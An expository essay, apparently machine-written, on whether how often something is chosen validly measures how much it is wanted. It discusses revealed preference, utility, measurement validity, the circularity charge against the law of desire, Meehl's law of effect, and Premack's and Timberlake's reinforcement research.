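# Is How Often Something Is Chosen a Valid Measure of How Much It Is Wanted?

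## What does it mean to measure wanting by counting choices?

Economists, psychologists and philosophers often judge how much someone wants a thing by how often that person chooses it. Shopkeepers do the same with sales figures. Whether the inference is sound depends on what "wanting" means and what else could make someone choose one thing more often than another.

Take a small case. A host offers a guest tea or coffee on ten mornings, and the guest takes tea on nine of them. An observer who has kept the tally might conclude any of the following:

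- The guest will probably take tea tomorrow.
- The guest prefers tea to coffee.
- The guest wants tea much more than coffee.

Each conclusion commits the observer to more than the one above it. The forecast requires only that whatever led to the nine teas will still be at work tomorrow, and the observer needn't know what it was. (Even the forecast has limits, because ten mornings is a small sample. If the guest's long-run rate were seven teas in ten, and one morning had no effect on the next, a run of ten mornings would still contain nine or more teas about 15% of the time.)

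To say that a guest prefers tea is to make a claim about why she chooses it. Suppose she takes tea every morning only because she wrongly believes the coffee is left over from the day before. We can still correctly predict that she will take tea tomorrow. But she doesn't prefer tea to the coffee in the pot, because she would take the coffee if she knew it was fresh.

Even if she does prefer tea, she may care very little about it. Someone with a faint liking for tea and no reason to choose anything else will take it every time, while someone who wants tea much more but gets bored easily may take it on only six mornings out of ten.

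What "much more" means also depends on the scale. An observer can represent a preference for tea over coffee as 2 for tea and 1 for coffee, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* explains, any other pair with a higher number for tea, such as 900 and 1, represents the ranking equally well. Comparing the sizes of two preferences requires an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful. Temperature in Celsius has such a scale, so the step from 10 °C to 15 °C is the same size as the step from 30 °C to 35 °C. Saying that one thing is wanted twice as much as another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as the scale for length does. If someone chooses nine teas and one coffee, the observer needs a further rule connecting the number of cups to the strength of wants to infer a ratio of wants, or even the size of the difference between them.

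### Choices, motives and abilities

*Choice frequency* is the share of the occasions when an option is on offer that an agent picks it. For this guest and tea, it is 0.9. Mornings when the host had run out of tea don't count, so the observer has to know what was on offer. The options open to an agent on an occasion make up the *choice set*, and an observer can get it wrong. The host thinks there are two options, but there may be four, since the guest could also ask for water or have nothing. Or the coffee jar may be empty without the host having noticed, in which case coffee isn't an option.

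A *revealed preference* is a ranking that an observer reads off from what an agent chooses among the options available. If the guest takes tea when she could have had coffee, her choice reveals a preference for tea, or so the usual thought goes. The simplest formal rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preference is this:

X is at least as good as Y if and only if the agent chooses X from some set of options that contains Y.

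X is strictly better than Y if X is at least as good as Y and Y is not at least as good as X. Oddly, applying this definition to all ten mornings together makes the guest indifferent between tea and coffee. Her nine choices of tea imply that tea is at least as good as coffee, and her one choice of coffee implies the reverse. She would also count as indifferent if the split were five to five or ninety-nine to one.

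To infer from the tally that she prefers tea, the observer has to explain why she chose coffee one morning. Perhaps the tea had run out that day, or her taste had changed. Or perhaps it was *choice noise*, meaning variation in choices between the same options that doesn't come from any change in what the agent prefers. For example, she may have been half asleep and reached for the wrong pot. So the simplest notion of revealed preference doesn't use frequencies. They matter only once the observer has assumed something about why choices vary.

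The third conclusion in the list was about strength. The *motivational strength* of a desire is how strongly it inclines the agent to try to act on it, whether or not she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) has the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and can't face going to the shop. She is inclined to get one, and would if it were less trouble, but she does nothing. The entry also gives the standard way to compare two desires. One is stronger than another if the agent is disposed to act on it rather than on the other when all else is equal, she believes that a separate action would satisfy each, and she believes that she can't satisfy both. A guest choosing between two full pots may well meet these conditions, and then her choice is good evidence of which desire is stronger. But an observer can't tell from the tally alone whether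 she meets them.

Even this definition leaves a puzzle. The entry gives the example of a person who wants a child called Cecilia to do well. That person will be readier to act for Cecilia's good when rested and cheerful than when sleepy or low. It would be strange to say that the desire for her welfare is weaker when the person is sleepy. More plausibly, the desire stays the same but has less effect on action. If so, someone's inclination to act can change without a change in how much they want the thing, and even a perfect measure of the inclination would not directly measure the desire.

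*Ability* is what the agent would bring about if she tried. *Believed ability* is the chance of success she expects from trying. Suppose the host's coffee machine works, but the guest thinks it's broken. She has the ability to make coffee, but her believed ability is close to zero. If the machine is broken and she thinks it works, she lacks the ability but her believed ability is high, and she will press the button and get nothing.

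Believed ability matters here because of how most philosophers connect desire with action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the most widely held kind of theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to get it. A common refinement is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about. On that view, the guest's desire for coffee affects what she does through her beliefs about the machine. If she thinks the button does nothing, she won't press it to get coffee, however much she wants some.

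### Two senses of "utility"

People who measure wants often report the result as a quantity of utility, a word with two meanings. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) trace the older meaning to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who understood utility in terms of pleasure and pain. They call it *experienced utility*, which is how good or bad an outcome feels. The newer meaning, *decision utility*, is the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions. Economists infer decision utility from choices and then use it to explain choices.

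Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The right-hand one works normally, but the left-hand one gives an electric shock when the patient takes out the toast. The patient gasps and pulls back, but has forgotten the shock by the next morning and is again indifferent between the two. Someone who counted only which toaster the patient used would probably find no lasting preference and would assign the toasters equal utility. That is correct as a measure of decision utility but badly wrong about what the patient experiences at breakfast.

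The paper's evidence suggests that such a gap can occur without amnesia. In one trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, the researchers prolonged the procedure for a randomly selected half by leaving the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination was over. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what had come just before, and the group that had it later rated the whole procedure more favourably. This result concerns memory, since no patient chose between a long procedure and a short one. But Kahneman and colleagues also report experiments in which people chose which of several episodes to repeat. They generally picked the one they remembered as better, and so exposed themselves to discomfort they could have avoided.

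People can be wrong about how much they will enjoy something, as well as about how much they enjoyed it. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) point out that people underestimate how far they will get used to changed circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to. A person who chooses by such a forecast can sincerely want something and consistently choose it, yet enjoy it less than the alternative.

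So a count of choices is at best a measure of decision utility. "Utility" without an adjective now normally means a number that represents an agent's preferences, and a high number does not guarantee pleasure.

### What would make the count a valid measure?

*Understanding Psychological Measurement*, by Jhangiani, Chiang and colleagues, describes measurement as assigning scores to individuals so that the scores represent some characteristic of theirs, as when someone steps on a bathroom scale. Scores can look orderly and still fail to represent the characteristic, so psychologists distinguish reliability from validity. A measure is *reliable* if repeated readings agree, and *valid* if the readings track the quantity it is supposed to measure.

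Suppose someone wants to know how warm a room is and hangs a thermometer just above the radiator. It shows 31 degrees every evening, so it is reliable. But it is measuring the heat from the radiator, so the reading will hardly change when the windows are open in January. A second thermometer on the same hook would give the same reading, but that would be little evidence that the room is 31 degrees. A thermometer on the far wall would reveal the mistake.

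Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, made this into a general test. They described reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as shown by agreement between attempts using methods as different as possible. They treated the two as regions of one continuum, since methods can be more or less independent. They also required that a measure *not* agree too well with measures of other things, which people forget more easily.

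One of their examples is a 1937 study that measured hunger, thirst and sexual drive in rats using two methods. One was an obstruction box, in which a rat has to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach what it is after, and the other was an activity wheel, which records how much the rat runs. If running in the wheel measured particular drives, then running when hungry should have correlated much more with crossing the barrier when hungry than with running when thirsty. Instead, hunger in the wheel had a correlation of 0.48 with hunger in the box and 0.87 with thirst in the wheel. The second figure is about as high as the correlation of each wheel measure with itself on a retest (0.83 for hunger, 0.92 for thirst). The two methods agreed even less for thirst, at 0.33. The wheel scores were very repeatable, but they seem to have depended mostly on how much a given rat runs in wheels. Campbell and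 Fiske concluded that the apparatus dominated the results, and they thought this was typical of research on individual differences.

According to *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), agreement between methods is only a sign of validity. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer meets this condition because warmth makes its liquid expand. For the breakfast tally to meet it, changes in how much the guest wants tea must cause changes in how often she takes it. This fails at the top of the scale, because a guest who already takes tea on ten mornings out of ten can come to want it far more without any effect on the count.

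To check whether the count measures how much the guest wants tea, an observer needs another kind of evidence, since watching her choose at the same table for ten more mornings would only repeat the method. Better evidence would come from how far she will walk for tea, what she gives up to get it, or what she says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire lists other things that typically go with wanting tea: the thought of it is pleasant, the lack of it is unpleasant, and one's mind keeps coming back to it. All of these can mislead, but probably in different ways, so if they rose and fell with the count, the observer would have some reason to trust it.

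That argument assumes that wanting and choosing are different things. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis of demand still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preference.

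His proposal raises the worry that the measure is true by definition. If "she wants tea more" just means "she takes tea more often", then no tally could be wrong about what she wants, and saying that she wanted the nine teas doesn't explain why she took them. The thermometer above the radiator can be wrong about the room only because the room's warmth is distinct from the reading.

If wanting and choosing are different things, a count of choices may also confuse not wanting something with not being able to get it. Suppose two guests, Ruth and Anna, have each chosen tea nine times and coffee once. Ruth finds coffee bitter and had one cup to be polite. Anna loves it, but it is kept in a jar with a stiff lid that her arthritic fingers can open only on a good day, and she doesn't like to ask for help. An observer who goes by the counts will conclude that Anna cares as little for coffee as Ruth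 does.

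## Is it circular to define the strength of a motive by what gets chosen?

Someone asks the host why his guest took tea this morning, and he answers that her desire for tea was stronger than her desire for coffee. When they ask how he knows, he replies that she took the tea. If he means nothing more than that by "stronger", he hasn't explained anything. In steps, the argument against him is this:

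1. By definition, the stronger of two motives is the one that prevails when the agent chooses.
2. According to the law of desire, an agent who acts intentionally acts on her strongest motive.
3. Put the definition into the law, and it becomes: an agent who acts intentionally acts on whichever motive prevails.
4. That would be true whatever the agent did, so no choice could ever count against it.
5. To explain why a motive prevailed, one has to cite something other than the fact that it prevailed.
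6. So if premise 1 is right, the strength of a motive can't explain a choice.

The host's best option is to give up premise 1 and define "stronger" differently. But then he has to check premise 2 again, because the law may be false under the new definition. Most of the debate is about whether any definition makes the law both true and informative.

### What the law of desire claims

The *law of desire* is the claim that people who act intentionally do what they are most strongly motivated to do at the time. It doesn't cover sneezes or stumbles, which are rarely intentional. Supporters of the law count failed attempts, so if the guest most wants tea, reaches for the pot and knocks it over, she has still acted as the law predicts. The law concerns only her motives when she acts, so it doesn't matter if she was set on a second slice of cake a minute ago and then changed her mind.

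Hannah Altehenger, in *Deliberative Agency, Self-Control, and the Divided Mind* (2021), traces the law to two influential views about action. One is that an event counts as an intentional action only if the agent's desires and beliefs together cause it in the right way. The other is that desires differ in their power to cause action. If both are true, it is natural to expect the most powerful desire to produce the action. Altehenger lists Donald Davidson, Alfred Mele and Neil Sinhababu among the law's many supporters, though she adds that none of them would accept it in such a crude form.

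Some philosophers find the law alarming. If people always act on their strongest motivation to do something there and then, they have very little ability to do otherwise while their motives stay as they are, as Barnes (2019) notes in *An Argument for the Law of Desire*. Jay Wallace, whose criticism Altehenger discusses, calls the underlying picture the "hydraulic model". On this model a person judges what she has most reason to do, and then her desires produce an action according to their strength. Whether the action matches the judgement is a matter of luck, he argues, so she is a bystander to her own behaviour. Self-control doesn't rescue her, in his view, because on the hydraulic model some desire has to set off the self-control as well. (Altehenger thinks the model can survive if the mind contains a separate set of deliberative desires, and only these can start an exercise of self-control.)

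If the law were merely true by definition, none of this would worry anyone, because "she acted on whichever motive prevailed" is compatible with any amount of freedom. So both the law's critics and its supporters must mean something more substantial by "strength."

### Reid's argument and his two tests

In *The Liberty of Moral Agents*, the fourth of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid criticized opponents who thought it self-evident that motives determine every deliberate action and that the strongest must prevail when motives conflict. He complained that none of them had explained how to tell which of two motives is stronger.

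Reid admits that comparing the strength of motives can be easy when they are of the same kind. A thousand-pound bribe, for instance, is plainly more tempting than a hundred-pound one. But people also have to choose between money and fame, or between duty and ambition, and it is much less clear what to compare in those cases. We must measure the strength of such motives either by their success or by something else. If we measure it by success, Reid says, then "the strongest motive prevails" means only that the strongest motive is the strongest motive, and nothing follows from that.

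Reid considers the reply that a motive's strength causes it to win, so we can infer the strength from the win. Similarly, when one pan of a balance sinks, we infer that it holds the heavier weight, even though "heavier" doesn't mean "in the pan that sank". Reid answers that this assumes motives are the only causes of action and the agent is as passive as the balance, which is what he and his opponents disagree about. He compares motives to lawyers pleading before a judge. The judge decides the verdict, so one lawyer's win is weak evidence that he is the more powerful pleader.

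Reid's complaint against his opponents is fair, but it doesn't refute the causal definition. He accuses them of assuming what they set out to prove, which is a different fault from choosing a definition that makes their claim trivially true. If a motive's strength is a cause of its winning, then "the strongest motive always prevails" could be false, just as the more powerful pleader can lose. Reid's comparison even helps the other side a little, because "powerful pleader" doesn't mean "won this case", and someone who has watched Smith in many courtrooms can say how good he is before the verdict.

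Reid then looks for a measure of strength that doesn't depend on success, and he finds two:

- **The effort of resisting.** Hunger, anger and other motives that people share with animals push us towards an action, and we feel how hard we have to work against the push. The stronger of two such motives is the one that is easier to give way to, or that takes more self-control to resist. Reid calls this the animal test.
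- **The verdict of judgement.** Other motives work by convincing us that we ought to do something, or that it would be good for us. The strongest of these is the one that it is most our duty, and most in the interest of our real happiness, to follow. Reid calls this the rational test.

Imagine a hungry woman who has promised the last slice of a pie to her sister. By the effort test her desire to eat it is the stronger motive, and by the judgement test the promise is. If she leaves the slice alone, the motive that was harder to resist has lost. If she eats it, the motive that her judgement favoured has lost. Reid concludes that the strongest motive does not always prevail by either test. (He makes an exception for animals. They seem to him to have no self-control, so with them the stronger impulse always wins.)

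Both tests make the law checkable, which was his aim, but it is less clear that either measures wanting. The effort test can't distinguish a stronger desire from weaker self-control, and a tired person may find every temptation harder to resist. The judgement test measures what someone has most reason to do, so a man who knows he should see the dentist would count as strongly motivated to go even if he dreads it and keeps putting it off. In *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, Derek Baker stays closer to wanting by starting from the question "What do I want to do?" He argues that a person's judgement about what she wants most helps to determine what she does want most.

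### Trivial or false?

In a 2008 blog post, *Dimensions of Desire*, Richard Chappell reached a similar conclusion about a thesis he had once accepted, that people always act to fulfil the most and strongest of their desires, given their beliefs. He argues that the thesis is either trivial or false.

The claim that people choose what they most want is trivial if we weight each desire by its eventual effect on behaviour. Chappell points out that we then can't tell what someone desires until she acts. He adds that decisions probably often depend on trivial features of the situation, such as which pot is nearer. If the strength of the guest's desire for tea is defined by her choice, moving the pots changes her desires, and it is hard to believe she had any stable desire before she sat down.

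The thesis is false if "strongest" means the desire that feels strongest, because people can override the urge that tempts them most. Chappell also considers a reading on which the strongest desire is for whatever end the person endorses on reflection. The thesis is false on that reading too, since people often fail to pursue the ends they think best. These readings are close to Reid's two tests and fail for much the same reasons.

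A reader commented under the post that a definition can be useful even when it tells us nothing new, since it is worth knowing what a word means. "Best-selling", for example, is a useful term that just means having sold the most copies, but calling a book last year's best-seller doesn't explain why it sold so well. Chappell similarly replies that if desires are only labels we attach after the act, they explain as little as the "dormitive virtue", the sleep-inducing power that a doctor in one of Molière's plays uses to explain why opium puts people to sleep.

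### Isn't "survival of the fittest" circular too?

Another comment under Chappell's post offers a more ambitious defence, which is that the same argument would refute the theory of evolution. Biologists talk about the survival of the fittest, but the phrase is empty if the fittest are by definition those that survive, and false by any independent standard of fitness. The commenter answers that "survival of the fittest" is a principle for constructing testable hypotheses rather than a testable hypothesis itself. Physicists treat forces in a similar way. When a body doesn't accelerate as they expect from the known forces on it, they keep the law and look for another force. The commenter says this is how they came to propose dark matter.

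The response given is that evolutionary theory contains much more than the claim that the fittest survive. But what more does the thesis about desires claim? The law connecting force with acceleration isn't trivial. It has so much support that a single measurement that contradicts it is more likely to be wrong than the law is.

Astronomers who propose dark matter to explain why stars move faster than expected can test the idea by checking whether it also bends passing light. Someone who proposes a hidden desire whenever a person does something surprising also needs a second effect to look for. If the surprising act is the only evidence of the desire, nothing could show that the proposal is wrong.

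Whether "survival of the fittest" explains anything depends on what "fitness" means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness points out. *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (Mills and Beatty, 1979) argues that the charge of circularity relies on the wrong meaning of the word. The paper defines fitness as a propensity, a built-in tendency to produce some result with a certain probability. An organism's fitness is its tendency to leave offspring, which may differ from the number it actually leaves.

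A well-known example in the philosophy of biology shows the difference. Two identical twins live in the same place. Lightning kills one before she has any children, and the other goes on to have some. If fitness were the actual number of offspring, the survivor would be fitter, even though the twins were physically identical. On the propensity view, they were equally fit and one was unlucky. So the fitter organism doesn't always do better, and when it does, that is an empirical fact rather than a consequence of the definition.

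Mills and Beatty compare fitness to solubility. A sugar lump is soluble even if it never leaves a dry cupboard, so "this soluble lump is dissolving" conveys more than the meaning of "soluble". However, *Fitness as a Function*, a later paper on the same debate, objects that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains dissolving, and at best points to an explanation. That seems right. Chemistry supplies the explanation for sugar. For an animal in a cold climate, the explanation might be the thickness of its fur, which a biologist can measure in autumn, before anyone knows which animals will live until spring.

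The comparison therefore partly supports the host, because a claim that sounds circular may be informative if its key term refers to a tendency that exists before the outcome. But biologists can also examine an animal's fur, which is evidence of that tendency separate from the outcome. The host would need similar evidence of the guest's desires, and the guest's choices alone don't provide it.

### Does it help to count many choices?

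Perhaps strength should be defined by repeated choices rather than a single one. "She wants tea more than coffee" would then mean that she takes tea on most mornings when both are available. This is an improvement, because one cup of coffee no longer reverses the ranking.

But this definition makes the law of desire false of anyone whose choices vary. On the one morning when the guest took coffee, she acted on the desire that was by definition weaker. If the host weakened the law to say that people *usually* act on their stronger motive, it would be empty again, because "stronger" now means "usually acted on".

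The tally still lets the host forecast tomorrow's choice by assuming that the future will resemble the past, but it doesn't explain that choice. If a bus has been late on nine of the last ten mornings, a passenger can sensibly expect it to be late tomorrow, but she can't explain the delay by saying that the bus is usually late. The cause might be roadworks or a driver who oversleeps, and the difference matters because the roadworks will finish in March.

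Reid also argued that successful predictions don't show that motives determine what people do. We often reason from people's motives to their actions, he says, and we are probably right much of the time. But we would expect this even if people were free to choose among the actions in their power, because they would still mostly do what pleases them now or what they think will benefit them later.

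He also has an example that is a problem for measuring motives by counting choices, though he used it for another purpose. A man who has to pay a shilling has two hundred of them, all worth the same to him and to the person he is paying. He picks one easily, with no motive for preferring it. Now suppose he always takes the coin nearest his thumb. An observer who tallied his choices by position would record a frequency of 100% for the nearest coin. By the frequency definition, the man wants to spend that coin far more than any other, even though he doesn't care which one he spends.

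A count is more useful as *evidence* of a tendency. In biology the number of offspring is evidence of fitness, and fairly good evidence when there are many organisms and luck evens out. Ten breakfasts could be evidence of a tendency to take tea in the same way. But a habit, or a coffee jar that she can't open, would also give the guest a tendency to take tea, so the host still has to show that wanting is behind it. (Economists have further resources here, such as checking whether choices are consistent with one another and predicting them in new situations.)

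### Strength as a power to produce attempts

Alfred Mele, one of the law's supporters, holds roughly that the strength of a desire lies in how it helps cause an attempt to satisfy it, as Burdman (2025) explains in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*. A strong desire for coffee has a lot of power to make a person try to get coffee, and a weak one has little. The desire has this power before the person makes any choice.

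The power may also never show in what the person does, most commonly because the person acts on a stronger desire. If the guest would love some coffee but loves tea even more, she takes tea, yet her desire for coffee may still be much stronger than that of someone who can hardly stand coffee. Burdman reports a more extreme case from Mele, in which lightning strikes a man and leaves him permanently unable even to attempt anything. Mele holds that there was still a fact about which of the man's desires was motivationally stronger at the time.

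Suppose the man was hesitating between ringing his brother and going to bed, and did neither. If the stronger desire is the one that prevails, then neither was stronger. If the stronger desire is the one he acts on more often, and he had never faced this choice before, that definition doesn't give an answer either. On Mele's account, one desire could still have been stronger, although nobody will ever learn which from what the man does.

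An opponent could deny this and insist that there was no fact about which desire was stronger until the man acted. The lightning case shows only that we can say without contradiction that the stronger desire didn't prevail. That doesn't prove the opponent wrong, but it is enough to block the step from premise 1 to the conclusion that the law is empty. If strength is a power, the law could be false, because some process between the desire and the attempt might favour the weaker desire. Sripada's *The Puzzle of Synchronic Self-Control and the Divided Mind* defends an account of willpower on which something like this happens.

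Mele's focus on attempts also helps. Some philosophers equate a desire with a disposition to act, but a person can be disposed to do something she doesn't want to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire reports an example from Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player believes that he will double-fault if he serves in a certain way, and the belief itself disposes him to serve that way. It doesn't follow that he wants to double-fault. Mele's version can probably handle this case, because the player isn't trying to double-fault.

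A "power to produce attempts" may be just another dormitive virtue. If the host knows about the power only from the guest's choice, citing it adds very little, though it can help rule out other explanations. "The cup broke because it was fragile" suggests that nobody hit it with a hammer, and "she took tea because she wanted it more" suggests that she didn't pick up the wrong pot by mistake. A fuller explanation would identify the physical basis of the power, as chemists can for the solubility of sugar. Burdman's summary of Mele leaves room for this, since the strength may belong to whatever physical state realises the desire. If scientists could identify that state and measure it before the choice, the power would be no more mysterious than solubility. Otherwise, the host would want evidence from effects of the desire other than the choice.

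### Does a desire have a single strength?

Mele's definition isn't circular, but it assumes that a desire's power comes in a single amount, so that one of two conflicting desires must be stronger unless they are equal. Joshua Gert doubts this. He proposes that two values may best describe the capacity of many desires to motivate, and that neither value is the desire's strength. If so, a desire may be neither weaker than, stronger than nor exactly as strong as one it conflicts with. He isn't claiming that strengths are vague or hard to discover, and he doesn't rely on the desires being incommensurable (having no common measure).

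Each desire could have two values, a *push* and a *hold*. One desire can then prevail over another whenever its push is greater than the other's hold.

| Desire | Push | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Go for a walk | 8 | 6 |
| Watch a film | 7 | 4 |
| Take a nap | 5 | 3 |

Either the walk or the film can prevail over the other, because the walk's push of 8 exceeds the film's hold of 4 and the film's push of 7 exceeds the walk's hold of 6. The same is true of the film and the nap, because the film's push of 7 exceeds the nap's hold of 3 and the nap's push of 5 exceeds the film's hold of 4. But the nap can't prevail over the walk, because its push of 5 doesn't exceed the walk's hold of 6. This pattern can't arise if each desire has a single, fixed strength. If "either can prevail" meant that two desires were equally strong, the walk would equal the film and the film would equal the nap. The walk would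 then have to equal the nap, but it beats the nap every time.

Someone who believes that each desire has a single strength can reply that this strength varies from evening to evening. If the desire for a walk varies between 6 and 8, the desire for a film between 4 and 7, and the desire for a nap between 3 and 5, the same three results follow, and on any given evening one desire is stronger than the other (ties aside). Observing which desires ever beat which others therefore won't settle who is right. Gert's proposal still seriously challenges the law of desire, because when neither desire is stronger, the agent has no strongest motive to act on. Anyone who defines the stronger desire as the one that wins will never notice this problem, because one desire wins in every choice.

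### Which definitions are circular?

The answer depends on what "stronger" means:

| The stronger motive is the one that ... | What happens to the law of desire | Circular? |
|---|---|---|
| prevails in this choice | It is true whatever the agent does | Yes |
| prevails in most such choices | It is false if choices vary, and "people usually act on the stronger motive" is true by definition | Yes, for the "usually" version |
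| takes more effort to resist | It is false of people, according to Reid | No |
| the agent's judgement favours | It is false whenever she acts against her judgement | No |
| has more power to produce attempts | It may be true or false | No |

Of the three definitions that avoid circularity, Mele's is the closest to what the host meant when he said that his guest took tea because she wanted it more. Under this definition, the nine cups of tea she chose are evidence of her stronger desire, provided that nothing else influenced her choices, rather than what that desire consists in. Economists who rely on choices alone have often wanted to do without hidden powers of this kind, so they need another way to show that their utility numbers do more than rename the choices.

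## How do defenders of choice-based measures answer the charge?

The host's claim that his guest took tea because she wanted it more can escape the charge of circularity if it could turn out to be false. Defenders of choice-based measures have pointed to two ways this could happen. A preference inferred from one set of choices may fail to predict choices in a different situation, or the choices may conflict with one another. Some economists instead accept that utility numbers only summarise choices, and argue that economics doesn't need them for anything else.

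### Testing a measure in a second situation

Psychologists studying learning met the same problem. According to Edward Thorndike's *law of effect*, animals tend to repeat actions that lead to a satisfying state of affairs. He defined such a state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. In 1947 Leo Postman warned that a critic could reword the law as "The animal does what it does because it does it".

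Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, replied by imagining a Martian who has never felt a need or a satisfaction and is watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after more runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian notices six things that happen only when it does:

- It ends up nearer a green wall.
- It twists its body to the right.
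- It enters a box with knots in the wood.
- It gets nearer the North Pole.
- It gets nearer a dynamo on the other side of the campus.
- It finds a cup of sunflower seeds.

The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds make a difference, and that they have much less effect on a rat that has just been fed.

So far the Martian knows only that seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. Meehl calls a stimulus a *reinforcer* if it strengthens at least one response that the animal can learn, so seeds could be a reinforcer without strengthening any other response. To find out whether they do, the Martian has to give the rat seeds for pressing levers, pulling chains and rolling marbles. Meehl's *Weak Law of Effect* says that anything that reinforces one learnable response will reinforce all of them. He avoids another circular definition by counting a response as learnable if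 any experience can strengthen it, with or without a reinforcer. His *Strong Law* adds that learning never strengthens a response without a reinforcer that works on all learnable responses. Experiments could show that either law is false, so neither is true by definition.

Meehl compares this to explaining that a door keeps closing because of a spring on the other side. People had to experiment to learn what springs do, but once they know, they can use a spring to explain why this particular door closes.

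Like the Martian, the host can test his inference. If he thinks his guest drank nine cups of tea because she wanted tea, he could move it to a kitchen two floors up, or offer her a cup in return for help with the crossword. If she won't climb the stairs or help with the crossword for tea, he was probably wrong about why she drank it at the table. "She took it because she wanted it" then implies that she would do other things for tea as well, and somebody can check whether she does.

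The law has exceptions, and Meehl needs a way to handle them without making it unfalsifiable. He says it would be nearly impossible to train a very hungry cat to carry a piece of fresh liver across the room, put it in a box and come back for a reward of food. The cat can learn to carry things, and food is a reinforcer for it, but it will eat the liver. Meehl lets a psychologist explain such a failure as interference, but only if some other experiment could confirm the interference. That is easy in the cat's case, because anyone can observe that a hungry cat eats liver.

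The Weak Law turned out to be false. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, review the evidence against it, including David Premack's finding that monkeys would do some things but not others for access to the same object. This supports Meehl's argument, because evidence could not have refuted the law if it were only a definition.

### Does the more frequent activity have the higher value?

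*Toward Empirical Behavior Laws* (Premack, 1959) argues that psychologists who ask whether something is a reinforcer must also ask which responses it is supposed to reinforce. Premack measured how much time an animal spends on each activity when all are freely available. According to his rule, an animal will do more of a less frequent activity to gain access to a more frequent one, but it won't do the reverse.

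This comes very close to measuring how much an animal values something by how often it chooses it, although Premack measured time spent rather than number of occasions. It also meets Meehl's requirement of a test in a second situation, because the observer ranks the activities when all are freely available and then checks the ranking when the animal must do one activity to get access to another.

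The early results were good. *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement* (Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner, 1967) describes an experiment in which Premack let children eat candy or play with a pinball machine. Those who had mostly eaten played more when playing earned them candy, but they didn't eat more when eating earned them time on the machine. For those who had mostly played, the results were reversed. Premack also changed the conditions for a group of rats so that they ran more than they drank at one time and drank more than they ran at another. Each time, they did more of the less frequent activity to get the more frequent one.

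Eisenberger and his co-authors then tested Premack's rule on 39 college students, who sat in front of a wheel they could turn and a bar they could press. For five minutes the students did as they liked, and 36 of them spent more time on the wheel than on the bar. For the next five minutes the wheel was locked, and each press of the bar unlocked it for ten seconds. Premack's rule predicts that these 36 students will press more than before. Fourteen of the 18 who had pressed least in the free period did press more, but only 7 of the 18 who had pressed most did.

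This seems to be because most of the keener pressers had already been pressing so often for its own sake that the same rate gave them about as much time on the wheel as before.

That suggested a different rule. Perhaps people work harder at one activity whenever carrying on as before would leave them short of the other, regardless of which they do more. To test this, Eisenberger and colleagues reversed the arrangement for 27 new students, who now had to turn the wheel ten times for each press of the bar. For 21 of them, the wheel had been the more frequent activity, and carrying on as before would leave them short of bar presses. By Premack's rule, these students shouldn't have turned the wheel more than before, since nobody should work at a favourite activity to earn a less favoured one. But 16 of the 21 did, and the median number of wheel movements (each an eighth of a turn) rose from 323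 to 695.

Having less else to do doesn't explain why the students turned the wheel. The experimenters tested this by forbidding another group to press the bar in the second period. All eight students in that group who were comparable to the 21 turned the wheel less, and their median fell from 226 to 106.

### Response deprivation

William Timberlake and James Allison developed this idea in 1974 under the name *response deprivation*. Suppose a rule demands an amount $I$ of one activity in return for an amount $C$ of another, and that when both are free the animal does $O_I$ of the first and $O_C$ of the second. The animal will do more of the first activity if

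$$\frac{I}{C} > \frac{O_I}{O_C}$$

In words, the rule has to charge more for the second activity than the animal would pay just by going on as usual. Imagine a girl who, left to herself, colours for 20 minutes and does sums for 5, so that the ratio on the right is 4. What she will do under a rule depends on how much colouring it demands for each minute of sums:

| Colouring needed for 1 minute of sums | Sums earned by her usual 20 minutes of colouring | Prediction |
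|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | She colours more |
| 4 minutes | 5 minutes | No change |
| 2 minutes | 10 minutes | She colours less, if she has to do the sums she earns |

A 1980 study that Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe found a result similar to the one in the top row. Schoolchildren freely chose colouring much more than arithmetic, but when a rule left them short of arithmetic, they coloured more to get it. Timberlake and another colleague showed in 1979 that rats would run more for access to food or eat more for access to a running wheel, depending only on how much of one activity was required for access to the other. The rats' overall feeding schedule stayed the same.

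These results are a problem for anyone who ranks the value of things by how often they are chosen. Suppose the guest who takes nine teas and one coffee may drink as many cups as she likes, but the host allows her a coffee only after every 20 teas. Because the rule requires more than her usual nine teas per coffee, the prediction is that she will drink more tea than usual to get the coffee. She would do so because she wants an occasional coffee and the rule has made it scarce, not because she wants coffee more than tea.

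How often people freely do something seems to show roughly how *much* of it they want, which differs from how much they want the next bit of it. Most people drink water far more often than champagne, but they pay more for champagne. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan make a similar distinction. They think free behaviour gives an estimate of the relative motivation behind different activities, but not a fixed ranking of what will reinforce what. They add that the estimate holds only for the circumstances in which the observer made it. A girl who has just spent an hour colouring at a friend's house will probably divide her next 25 minutes differently than she otherwise would.

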